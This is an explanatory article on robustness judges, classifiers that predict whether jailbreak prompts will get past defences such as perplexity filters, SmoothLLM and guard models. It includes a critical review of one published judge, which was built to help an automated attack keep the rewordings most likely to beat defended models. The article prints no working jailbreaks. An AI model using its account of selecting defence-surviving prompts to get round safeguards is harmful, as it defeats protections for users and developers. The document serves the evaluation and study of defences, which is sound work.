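# Robustness judges for jailbreak prompts: predicting which attacks survive a range of defences, and how far the predictions can be trusted

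## Jailbreak prompts, defences and the judges that score them

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak prompt rewords such a request, or wraps it in other text, to get the answer that the model would otherwise withhold. Developers add defences against these prompts, and attackers look for prompts that get past the defences too. Both want to know which prompts will still work against a defended model. They can test each prompt on defended models, or they can use a robustness judge, a classifier that reads only the prompt and predicts whether it will succeed against them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed the idea in *One Model Transfer to All* and called their classifier a "universal robustness judgment model".

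Vulnerability to jailbreaks varies widely between developers' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain of misuse. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The ordinary test

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a model aligned when its outputs follow its developer's rules. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model break those rules, which needn't concern anything dangerous. For example, a publisher might run a chatbot about a detective novel and forbid it to reveal the murderer. The chatbot refuses to answer "Who did it?", so a tester rewords the request and asks for the inspector's diary entry on the night of the arrest.

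The tester sends this prompt to the target model, here the chatbot plus whatever defence the publisher has added, and collects the answer. A response judge, either a person or another model, reads the answer and outputs 1 if it gives the murderer away and 0 if it doesn't. The tester does the same for every request on a list, typically a few hundred at most. The share of 1s is the attack success rate, or ASR:

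$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M_D(p_i)\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the jailbreak prompt made from request $i$, $M_D$ is the target model $M$ behind defence $D$, and $J$ is the response judge. The definition comes from *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), with the defence added to the notation.

The formula doesn't specify how many tries each request gets, which greatly affects the result. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran one attack against Claude Sonnet 4 and got an ASR of 12% on single tries, but 44% when they allowed 15 tries per request and counted any success. On Vicuna, an older open model, the ASR for requests with no jailbreak rose from 33% on single tries to 98% with 80 tries.

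Repeated tries help because models choose their words partly at random. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sampled ten independent answers per prompt. The judge's score stayed the same for most prompts, but for nearly one in five it covered the whole range. Short lists of requests also add noise. For 75 successes out of 150, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 42% to 58%. The response judge also makes mistakes, which carry over into the ASR.

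### What the defences do

Safety training changes the target model itself. People or AI models rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answers more likely. The results vary widely between models. In a large comparison of attacks and defences, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates below 3% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with no added defence, and above 20% for DeepSeek-R1.

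A likelihood filter blocks prompts that look improbable as text. It uses a language model to compute the average negative log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word),

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}),$$

and rejects the prompt $X$ if the result exceeds a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest value among a standard list of plain harmful requests. By construction, then, those requests all pass. What the filter catches is the gibberish that optimisation algorithms tend to produce. When Luo and Han put such a filter in front of Vicuna, the ASR of one attack of this type fell from 93% to 1%, while the other four attacks stayed at 94% or higher.

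In the rewording defence, another model paraphrases the prompt before the target model receives it. This is meant to keep the meaning of an ordinary question while removing the exact wording that an attack relies on. Jain and colleagues also tested this defence, and warn that it can make answers to ordinary questions worse.

A perturbation defence collects answers to several randomly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority. SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, randomly changes individual characters and returns a safe answer unless more than half of the answers are jailbroken, in which case it returns one of those. This works against machine-optimised strings, whose ASR could fall below 1% after a tenth of their characters were changed. Readable prompts are less fragile, and changing characters also hurts ordinary use. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks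 via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore proposes changing the wording of each copy while keeping its meaning.

A defensive prompt or suffix is fixed text that the system adds to the user's message. It can be a plain instruction, such as the "self-reminder" described in *JailbreakZoo* (2024), which goes before and after the message and tells the model to answer responsibly. It can also be a string that an algorithm has optimised to trigger refusals. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, report that their optimised suffix reduced the ASR to 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2. Luo and Han tried the same method on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and it lowered the ASR of their five attacks by an average of 2%. The models, attacks and numbers of tries differ, so neither result refutes the other, but the results are too far apart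 to quote either figure without its conditions.

Altered decoding changes how the model picks its next token. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely opening, words such as "Sorry" remain among the top candidates. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model to refuse harmful requests. For the first few tokens of each answer, they replaced each token's original probability $p$ with $p + \alpha(p' - p)$, where $p'$ is the second copy's probability and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. They decoded the rest of the answer normally.

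A guard model is a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts before the target model answers, or harmful answers before they reach the user. Guard models did best in Luo and Han's comparison, where the strongest single input guard cut attack success rates by an average of 80%.

### Three classifiers that are easy to confuse

A guard model, a response judge and a robustness judge may all be fine-tuned language models that output a 0 or a 1. They differ in what input they take, when they run, and how their output is used.

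| Classifier | Reads | When | Use of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | The prompt, or the prompt and the answer | While the system is in operation | Blocks the exchange or lets it through |
| Response judge | The answer, usually alongside the request | After the answer exists | Counts towards the ASR |
| Robustness judge | The jailbreak prompt only | Before anyone runs anything | Stands in for a test |

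In the detective novel example, the guard model finds nothing forbidden in the request for a diary entry and lets it through as harmless. The robustness judge predicts from the same text that the prompt will succeed. The chatbot then writes an entry that names no one, so the response judge records a failure. If the tester sends the prompt again and the new entry names the gardener, the response judge records a success. The other two verdicts stay the same because the prompt hasn't changed.

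The guard model is part of the defended system, so its decision helps determine whether an attack succeeds. The response judge determines what counts as success, and the robustness judge has to predict the outcome.

In practice, defences and judges overlap a little. A guard model on the output side reads answers, as a response judge does, and SmoothLLM needs a response judge inside the defence to take its majority vote. It's therefore safer to classify a component by its job than by the model that does it.

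### How to measure a classifier

As a made-up example, suppose someone runs a robustness judge on 200 jailbreak prompts and then tests all of them against a defended model.

| | Prompt succeeded | Prompt failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge predicted success | 30 | 20 |
| Judge predicted failure | 10 | 140 |

The judge was right 170 times out of 200, an accuracy of 85%. Predicting failure every time would have scored 80%, so the judge was only 5 percentage points better.

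Precision is the share of predicted successes that were real (30 of 50, or 60%). Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge labelled as successes (30 of 40, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of failures that the judge labelled as successes (20 of 160, or 12.5%).

Precision depends on how common successful prompts are in the test set. If the set gains 600 more prompts that fail, and the judge's true and false positive rates stay the same, the judge will raise 95 false alarms against the same 30 hits. Precision drops from 60% to 24%, although the judge is no worse. A precision figure from a set with many successful prompts therefore doesn't apply to a well-defended model, where successes are rare.

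With "attack" as the positive class, the likelihood filter of Jain and colleagues had a true positive rate close to 100% on machine-optimised prompts. Its false positive rate on ordinary instructions averaged 6%, or 9% in a version that checks the text in short windows. Jain and colleagues considered this too high for a filter that discards what it flags.

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more true positives but also lets in more false positives. AUROC summarises this trade-off across all cut-offs. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one (counting ties as half). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

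AUROC measures only how well a judge ranks prompts. A judge is calibrated if its scores match the observed success rates, so that about 70% of the prompts it scores at 0.7 succeed. If the judge in the table had given 0.9 to each of the 50 prompts it favoured, it would have been overconfident, because only 60% of them succeeded. Halving all its scores would change every probability but not the AUROC. A judge that gave every prompt a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, where 40 of 200 succeeded, but useless for choosing between prompts. Picking the ten most promising prompts requires a good ranking, while averaging the scores to estimate ASR requires calibration.

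### Why anyone wants a predictor

Direct testing takes a lot of compute because each attack has to be run against each defence on each model. The comparison by Shen and colleagues covered 49 models, 19 attacks and 9 defences and used over 3 billion tokens. A full grid of that size has 8,379 combinations, each with its own list of requests, and repeating runs to average out randomness adds to the total. Luo and Han used about 2,200 GPU-hours but tested only five of their 19 attacks against defences, because testing every attack against every defence would have been "prohibitively expensive".

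Some defences and attacks require even more computation. A perturbation defence that uses ten copies of the prompt needs ten answers, where an undefended model needs one. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG, a common optimisation method, takes 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) to produce each prompt. An attacker who rebuilds the prompt for every new defence has to repeat that computation each time.

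A tester also cannot fill in the missing cells from averages. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models under identical conditions. The mean ASR on GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B had a mean of 9%, and half of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

If a robustness judge works, it replaces each of these runs with one quick reading of the prompt. Li and colleagues fine-tuned theirs in about five GPU-hours, not counting the direct tests that produced its training labels.

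## What it means for a prompt to survive a range of defences

A robustness judge gives each jailbreak prompt a single score, but the prompt has a different chance of success for every combination of model and defence. That chance is the survival probability:

$$s(x; M, d) = \Pr\big[c(M_d(x)) = 1\big]$$

Here $x$ is the jailbreak prompt and $M_d$ is the target model $M$ behind defence $d$. The success criterion $c$ equals 1 if the answer really breaks the rule in question and 0 if it doesn't. Testers can't observe $c$ directly, so they rely on a response judge, whose mistakes bias the estimate.

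The definition uses a probability because the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Even an estimate from ten tries has a standard error of 0.16 if the true probability is 0.5.

### Combining the probabilities

Suppose a tester knows the survival probabilities of three prompts against four defences on the same model. The numbers are made up.

| Prompt | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 | Defence 4 | Mean | Minimum | Count above 0.5 |
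|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.675 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

To rank the prompts, the tester must reduce each row to one number. A weighted mean, $\sum_d w_d\, s(x; M, d)$ with weights that add up to 1, gives the chance of success against a defence drawn at random with those weights. It suits an attacker who doesn't know which defence a system uses but knows roughly how common each one is. The minimum gives the chance of success against the defence that works best on that prompt. The tester can also count the defences that the prompt beats more often than a chosen threshold, here half the time.

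With equal weights, the mean ranks the prompts A, B, C. The minimum ranks them B, C, A, and the count ranks them A, C, B. Each prompt comes last under one of the rules.

Small changes to the set-up can also change the ranking. B sits exactly on the threshold, so counting "at least 0.5" instead of "above 0.5" would move B from last place to first. A has a higher mean than B only if the fourth defence carries less than 4/9 of the weight. If the tester drops that defence, A ranks first under all three rules. Calling a prompt "robust" is therefore meaningless without stating the set of defences, the weights and the rule.

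The same thing happens with real data. Li and colleagues measured the success rates of several attacks against six defences. These rates describe whole attacks rather than single prompts, but the arithmetic is the same. On the model Guanaco-7b, the attacks ReNeLLM and AmpleGCG averaged 29% and 20%. Against the defence that worked best on each attack, ReNeLLM succeeded 2.6% of the time and AmpleGCG 6.6%, so ranking them by the minimum reverses the order.

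That reversal is fragile, though, because it rests on 5 successes against 13 in 196 requests. It disappeared when Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as the response judge, which changed the lowest counts to 8 for ReNeLLM and 4 for AmpleGCG. A minimum depends on a single cell of the table, often one with very few successes. It also tends to be too low, because it is the smallest of several noisy estimates. With ten tries per defence, prompt B's measured minimum would average about 0.34 instead of the true 0.5.

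Weighting every defence equally is also a choice. Three of the six defences that Li and colleagues tested add a fixed text to the prompt, so one kind of defence gets half the weight in their average. Giving each of the four kinds the same weight would raise their own attack's average on Vicuna-7b from 52% to 56%. The ranking would stay the same, but adding more near-duplicate defences could change it.

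A scoring system can also mix rules. A draft scale from Anthropic rates the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity by adding up four scores: how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. A robustness score could likewise use the mean but assign zero to any prompt that always fails against some essential defence. In the example, that would rank the prompts B, C, A.

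### Four meanings of "universal"

People who test safeguards usually call a jailbreak universal if it works across requests, so that an attacker can insert almost any harmful request into one template. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic answer. Anthropic's scale also uses "universality" this way, to mean the number of tasks a jailbreak works on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating that includes a jailbreak's "scope", according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

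The *AI Security Leaderboard* counts jailbreaks that are universal across requests, meaning that they work on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain of misuse. The testers, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, assembled attacks from 67 building blocks. They picked 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced tester design 500 more. They screened these on small samples, then ran those that passed on 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

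| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 designed by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The testers found no universal jailbreak for the earlier models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for the two models where none was found, if one exists at all. It also warns that finding none doesn't show that a model is secure. The testers left out attacks that adapt to the target by trial and error, which can be especially effective against strong safeguards.

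The Leaderboard's definition takes the maximum over domains, because a jailbreak has to pass the bar in only one. A jailbreak that worked on 80% of cyber requests and on nothing else would count as universal, although its mean over the five domains would be 16%. Totals can also hide changes within domains. In biology, the number of expert-designed universal jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains stayed about the same or got worse.

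"Universal" can also mean that a prompt works across models. Li and colleagues tested 50 of their prompts that had succeeded on Llama 2 on other models. The prompts succeeded 84% of the time on Vicuna-13b, 74% on GPT-4 and 40% on Claude 3.

A prompt is universal across defences if it keeps working when the defence changes and the model stays the same. Testing this requires control over the defence, which outsiders don't have for a commercial model because they can reach it only through the developer's safeguards. The Leaderboard therefore measures each model together with its safeguards, and we can't tell from its results how much of the difference between Grok and Claude comes from the models and how much from the safeguards.

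Finally, "universal" can describe the judge. Li and colleagues use it to mean that a single trained classifier can assess prompts for any target model and a wide variety of defences. A judge can be universal in this sense even if no prompt is. For example, if every prompt failed against every defence, a judge that always predicted failure would always be right.

Such a judge takes only the prompt as input, so its score $f(x)$ can't change with the model or the defence. In the example, A beats B against three defences and loses against the fourth, so any fixed pair of scores gets their order wrong for at least one defence. A single judge can rank prompts correctly for every defence only if the correct order is the same for all of them, which has to be tested empirically.

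### Comparing the same quantity

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe what a tester must specify before an attack success rate has a definite meaning. Their "probabilistic threat model" has three parts:

- a success criterion, which determines which answers to a request count as undesirable behaviour
- a distribution of requests, meaning the population that the test list represents
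- conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information, and whether the attacker can develop prompts on the target model itself

These three parts define a true probability of success, which the measured ASR estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are. Their example is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. More patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

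The distribution of requests is easy to get wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Ten were about political activities, and they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of these, arguably violate it for seven, and not violate it for two. Another request on the list asks for tips on using adult dating apps. A prompt built around that request may get past almost any defence, but only because there's little reason to block it.

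A robustness score needs all three parts of the threat model, as well as the set of defences, the weights and the combining rule. If two papers differ in any of these, their scores may measure different things.

### Repeated tries

The number of tries is one of the conditions. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

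$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The testers had sampled one answer per request for the attack with the 31% rate. For the other attack, they had sampled 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and in effect counted a success if any of those answers succeeded.

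Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment. The success rate on single tries stayed near 20% under most settings, but the success rate over 49 tries rose with the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance on each try adds up to a large one over many tries.

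The average attack success rate (ASR) on single tries isn't enough to predict the ASR over many tries. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR is 20% on single tries and still 20% after 49. If all 100 requests succeed a fifth of the time, the ASR is also 20% on single tries but almost 100% after 49.

Repeated attempts can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests with no jailbreak to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different response judges, so the 5-point gap is only a rough guide.

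More tries can also reorder the prompts in the example. With ten independent tries against each defence, the mean rises to 0.75 for A, 0.92 for C and 0.999 for B. A had the highest mean on single tries but now has the lowest, because more tries don't help against a defence that always stops it.

Real attempts aren't independent or equally likely to succeed. In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan held a public contest in which people tried to break 26 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. At that rate, 100 independent tries would produce at least one success 94% of the time. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them ever broke a model. Some probably made only a few attempts. Success rates per attempt also ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% depending on the model, and presumably varied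 with skill too. Converting a rate per attempt into a rate per attacker requires knowing how the successes cluster.

### Can a future defence belong to the set?

Li and colleagues write that their judge works "even in unseen scenarios". All the defences they tested already existed, so "unseen" means that those defences weren't in the judge's training data. It is harder to tell whether a score can also cover defences that nobody has invented yet.

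One objection is that $s(x; M, d)$ is undefined without a specific defence $d$, and nobody can say how much weight an unknown defence should get. The minimum over all possible defences is uninformative because it is zero for every prompt. For any prompt, there is a possible defence that blocks exactly that text and nothing else. Limiting the set to practical defences doesn't exclude it, since it would hardly inconvenience ordinary users.

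Developers design new defences in response to known attacks, so future defences also aren't a random sample from the same population as today's. The *AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that exact copies of public jailbreak prompts will work less well, since developers patch the ones that circulate widely. A new type of defence can also make old results obsolete. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested guard models with outside attackers, and none of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that had worked on models without these classifiers.

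On the other hand, many future defences will be existing ones that a developer hasn't installed yet. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness its testers found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against these classes. For a model with weak safeguards, evidence about today's best defences may therefore be a good guide to the defences it will have next year. An attack's mechanism also lasts longer than its wording. The Leaderboard's testers adapted public techniques into new prompts because they expected the mechanisms to keep working even after developers had patched the original text. A judge that had learned to recognise such mechanisms could predict, to some extent, which prompts will survive future defences.

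These arguments support a forecast about future defences, but they don't make those defences part of the set. A forecast needs a date, as does a rating on Anthropic's severity scale. A hypothetical jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been rated serious in December 2021, but gets the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw. A tester could check such a forecast by recording a judge's scores on a given date, waiting for developers to release new defences, and then running the same prompts against them.

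## How a universal robustness judge is built and tested

Li and colleagues built their robustness judge as part of an automated attack. A search rewords harmful requests, the judge helps select which rewordings to keep, and a second model learns from those to write similar ones. The researchers report that the judge also works for models and defences not used in its training. How far that claim can be trusted depends on what the training labels recorded and how they tested the judge.

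### The training labels

The search started from 150 harmful requests and targeted the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with no added defences. It produced 49,125 prompts that got past the model's own safety training, an average of 328 per request.

Li and colleagues then ran every prompt through SmoothLLM, the perturbation defence. They made 20 randomly altered copies of each prompt and counted how many still got a harmful answer, which took 982,500 answers in total. SmoothLLM goes by the majority, so 11 or more successes counted as robust. Because the alterations are random, a prompt near the middle could easily have landed on the other side. They therefore dropped every prompt with 9 to 13 successes. If $k$ is the number of successful copies, the label $y$ is

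$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 14 \\ 0 & \text{if } k \le 8 \\ \text{dropped} & \text{if } 9 \le k \le 13 \end{cases}$$

This left 42,730 examples, 87% of the original set. They used these to fine-tune another 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which reads a prompt and outputs 1 or 0.

Li and colleagues chose SmoothLLM because it gives a count out of 20, whereas a defence that changes the prompt only once gives a yes or no. That isn't a strong reason, because a model's answers vary between tries, and running the same prompt 20 times against any defence also gives a count out of 20. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) treats the success rate this way, as a property of one prompt on one model, and predicts it by ranking prompts instead of sorting them into two classes.

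The choice also means that the labels reflect resistance only to altered characters, which readable prompts like these withstand better than machine-optimised strings do. In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM still halved the success rate of one readable attack on Vicuna and GPT-4, and divided it by 29 on GPT-3.5. A prompt that survives altered characters may still be stopped by a guard model or a defensive suffix.

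Robey and colleagues also noticed that when a prompt was heavily perturbed, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several response judges count that reply as a jailbreak, so a prompt could get the label 1 just because the perturbation made it unreadable. Li and colleagues altered 10% of the characters in their later tests, but they don't give the percentage for the training labels.

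### What the labels measure

The label conflates how reliably a prompt works with no defence with how much the perturbation weakens it. A prompt enters the training set once it has succeeded on the undefended model, so one with a true success rate of 30% there can get in by luck. Even if altering its characters had no effect, that prompt would probably succeed on about 6 of its 20 copies and get the label 0. This would train the judge to classify the prompt as not robust because it was weak before any perturbation.

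*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) studied how much such luck matters. When an attack counted as successful only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful", attack success rates (ASRs) were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The drop came from randomness in the response judge, which disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero. Li and colleagues' default response judge is a small classifier that presumably always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so the luck in their data comes mostly from the target model. They could have separated the two properties by also running 20 unaltered copies of each prompt and comparing the counts.

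The mixture does no harm for predicting whether a prompt beats a defended model, since a weak prompt will usually fail there too. But it matters for interpretation, because a judge trained on these labels may have learned to recognise strong jailbreak prompts in general without learning anything about defences.

The classifier's instruction defines a robust sentence as one where, after random perturbations, "you can still correctly understand its original meaning", but the label records whether the attack worked. A prompt can keep its meaning and still fail because the target model interprets it correctly and refuses. Clear harmful intent might even make a refusal more likely.

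This mismatch may not matter much. The fine-tuning changed all the classifier's parameters and went through the examples eight times, so the labels probably had far more influence than the wording. The instruction could still affect predictions for prompts unlike those in the training set, where the training examples help less. Retraining with a neutral instruction would show whether the mismatch matters, and would take another five GPU-hours.

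### Noise in the labels

A count out of 20 is an estimate of the true success rate per copy. Li and colleagues don't calculate the resulting errors, but the binomial distribution gives them if the copies succeed or fail independently. The last column of the table gives the chance of beating the version of SmoothLLM they used for testing, which takes a majority vote over ten copies.

| True success rate per copy | Gets label 0 | Dropped | Gets label 1 | Beats ten-copy SmoothLLM |
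|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 1% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 69% | 6% | 38% |
| 60% | 6% | 69% | 25% | 63% |
| 70% | 1% | 39% | 61% | 85% |
| 80% | 0% | 9% | 91% | 97% |

The dropped range is centred slightly above half. It removes two counts that SmoothLLM would treat as failures (9 and 10) and three that it would treat as successes (11 to 13). The labels are therefore a little stricter than the defence itself. A prompt whose copies each have a 50% chance of succeeding is about four times as likely to be labelled 0 as 1.

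Dropping the middle worked as intended, though, because this kind of noise is small for most of the training set. Only 13% of the prompts fell in the dropped range, and prompts with a true rate of 50% fall there 69% of the time. There can't have been many more than 9,300 such prompts, or more would have been dropped. About 2,900 of those would have stayed, making up less than 7% of the training set.

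It has a cost when someone measures the judge's accuracy. A real search will hand the judge borderline prompts along with clear ones, so a test set cleaned in the same way would make the judge look better than it is in use. An alternative is to keep all 49,125 prompts and train on the counts, by minimising

$$-\big[k \log f(x) + (20-k)\log(1-f(x))\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the judge's score for prompt $x$. For a prompt with $k$ successes, the minimum is at $f(x) = k/20$. A prompt with 10 successes then teaches the judge to output about 0.5, and the training aims directly at calibrated scores.

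### 42,730 prompts from 150 requests

Rewordings of the same request resemble each other, and some requests are easier than others whatever the wording. Each additional rewording therefore adds less information than a prompt for a new request would. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. For $n$ examples in equal groups of size $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes in the same group, it is

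$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is 42,730 and $m$ is about 285 prompts per request. Li and colleagues don't report the correlation. The effective sample size would be about 1,450 if the correlation were 0.1, 500 if it were 0.3, and 300 if it were 0.5.

With a correlation of 0.3, generating ten times as many rewordings of the same 150 requests would raise the effective sample size from 496 to only 500. Spreading the original 42,730 prompts over 300 requests would almost double the effective sample size. The formula strictly applies to estimating an average, such as the share of prompts that survive, so it is only a rough guide to how much a classifier can learn. But it suggests that the number of requests limits this training set far more than the number of prompts.

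### The evidence that the judge works

The obvious way to test the judge is to score new prompts, run them against defended models and compare the scores with the results. Neither the preprint of Li and colleagues nor the version in the ICLR 2025 proceedings contains such a comparison. Neither version reports accuracy, recall or calibration on held-out prompts, or how many of the training examples were labelled 1. An accuracy figure would be hard to interpret without that share. Li and colleagues' unfiltered search later beat SmoothLLM on Llama 2 for 16% of requests. If the training prompts survived at a similar rate, a classifier that always output 0 would be right 84% of the time.

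They tested the judge indirectly by running the search on 196 requests, once without the judge and once with its score as an extra criterion for keeping a prompt. They then compared attack success rates on three models behind four defences. Of these, DPP and RPO add a fixed text to the prompt, and Paraphrase rewords it.

| Target model | SmoothLLM | DPP | RPO | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 15.8% → 25.5% | 28.1% → 39.3% | 47.4% → 68.9% | 38.3% → 54.1% |
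| Vicuna | 28.1% → 58.2% | 2.6% → 6.1% | 34.7% → 53.1% | 42.3% → 66.3% |
| Guanaco | 28.6% → 64.8% | 11.2% → 24.0% | 53.1% → 80.6% | 45.9% → 81.6% |

The ASR rose for all twelve pairs of model and defence, and the mean went from 31.3% to 51.9%. The judge's labels came from just one of these pairs, Llama 2 with SmoothLLM. On the six pairs where both the model and the defence were new, the mean rose from 31.6% to 52.0%, about the same improvement as overall.

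This result is evidence of transfer. If the judge had learned only how Llama 2 reacts to misspelled prompts, it probably wouldn't help against a paraphraser on Guanaco. The result also can't come from a judge that only recognises easy requests, because both versions of the search faced the same 196 requests, and a judge that gave every rewording of a request the same score would have had no way to pick better ones.

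In a second comparison, Li and colleagues trained one prompt-writing model on the output of the unfiltered search and another on prompts that the judge had approved. The mean ASR was 42.9% for the model trained without the judge and 58.6% for the model trained with it, and the version with the judge again did better on all twelve pairs. Even without the judge, the trained model's success rate against defences was more than 11 points higher than that of the unfiltered search, which Li and colleagues attribute to the instruction they gave the model.

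The twelve pairs are not fully independent, because they share the same requests and three of the same models. The weakest result, Vicuna with DPP, is a rise from 5 successes to 12 out of 196, which could easily be chance. The rise on the training pair, from 31 to 50, is harder to attribute to chance.

Oddly, the judge helped least on the model that supplied its labels. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose by a factor of 1.8 on the training pair and by factors of 2.1 to 5.2 on the eight pairs with a new model. The judge may have learned something general that has more effect on models with weaker safety training, or it may pick up a property of prompts that has little to do with SmoothLLM.

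### How good a judge would produce these results

Even with the judge's help, the attack failed on 48% of requests on average. Li and colleagues don't state how many tries each request got in this comparison. If each got one, about half of the prompts the judge approved failed, and if each got several, a larger share did, because one success is enough for a request to count.

The rise from 31.3% to 51.9% multiplies the odds of success by 2.4. Under the simplifying assumptions that each request had one try and the judge only filtered a fixed pool of prompts, this factor equals the judge's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. The judge would then be 2.4 times as likely to approve a prompt that survives as one that fails. For comparison, a judge that approves 75% of surviving prompts and 12.5% of failing ones has a ratio of 6.

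The ratio does not determine recall. The same results could come from a judge that approves half of all prompts and finds 83% of the robust ones, or from one that approves a tenth and finds 17%. Low recall matters little to an attacker who can easily generate more rewordings, but it would be a serious fault for someone who wants to know whether a set of prompts contains any robust ones.

The published scores don't help either, because the three examples that Li and colleagues print with the judge's score are all successful attacks that scored 0.99. Examples with low scores, or failed attacks with high scores, would have been more informative. The score also can't be read as a probability of success against every defence. In the table, approved prompts succeeded for 6% of requests on Vicuna with DPP and for 82% on Guanaco with Paraphrase.

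### Other explanations for the improvement

The judge was probably trained on most of the test requests. Li and colleagues started from 780 requests and describe three subsets: 150 for training the judge, 579 for training the prompt-writing model, and 196 for testing. They state that the set of 579 overlaps with neither of the others. That leaves 201 requests for the other two sets, which add up to 346. If the stated sizes are right, those two sets share at least 145 requests, or 74% of the test set. Li and colleagues don't mention this overlap, and one of the stated sizes may be a misprint.

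The judge would then have learned from hundreds of labelled rewordings of nearly every request in its training set, and in the test it chose between further rewordings of mostly the same requests. It may have learned, for example, that replacing a particular word in a particular request usually gets past Llama 2. Such knowledge could well carry over to Vicuna and Guanaco, which are both fine-tuned from Llama models, but it would be useless for a new request. The results are thus better evidence of transfer to new models and defences than to new requests.

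The judge may also give higher scores to prompts that ask for less. To check whether rewordings kept the meaning of the original request, Li and colleagues measured how similar the two were. Adding the judge lowered the average similarity on all three models.

| Target model | Similarity without judge | Similarity with judge | Rise in mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 15 points |
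| Vicuna | 79.7 | 77.0 | 19 points |
| Guanaco | 83.4 | 78.6 | 28 points |

Across the three models, larger drops in similarity came with larger rises in ASR. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the drop on Llama 2 is tiny. Still, similarity again fell slightly on all three when Li and colleagues added the judge to the prompt-writing model.

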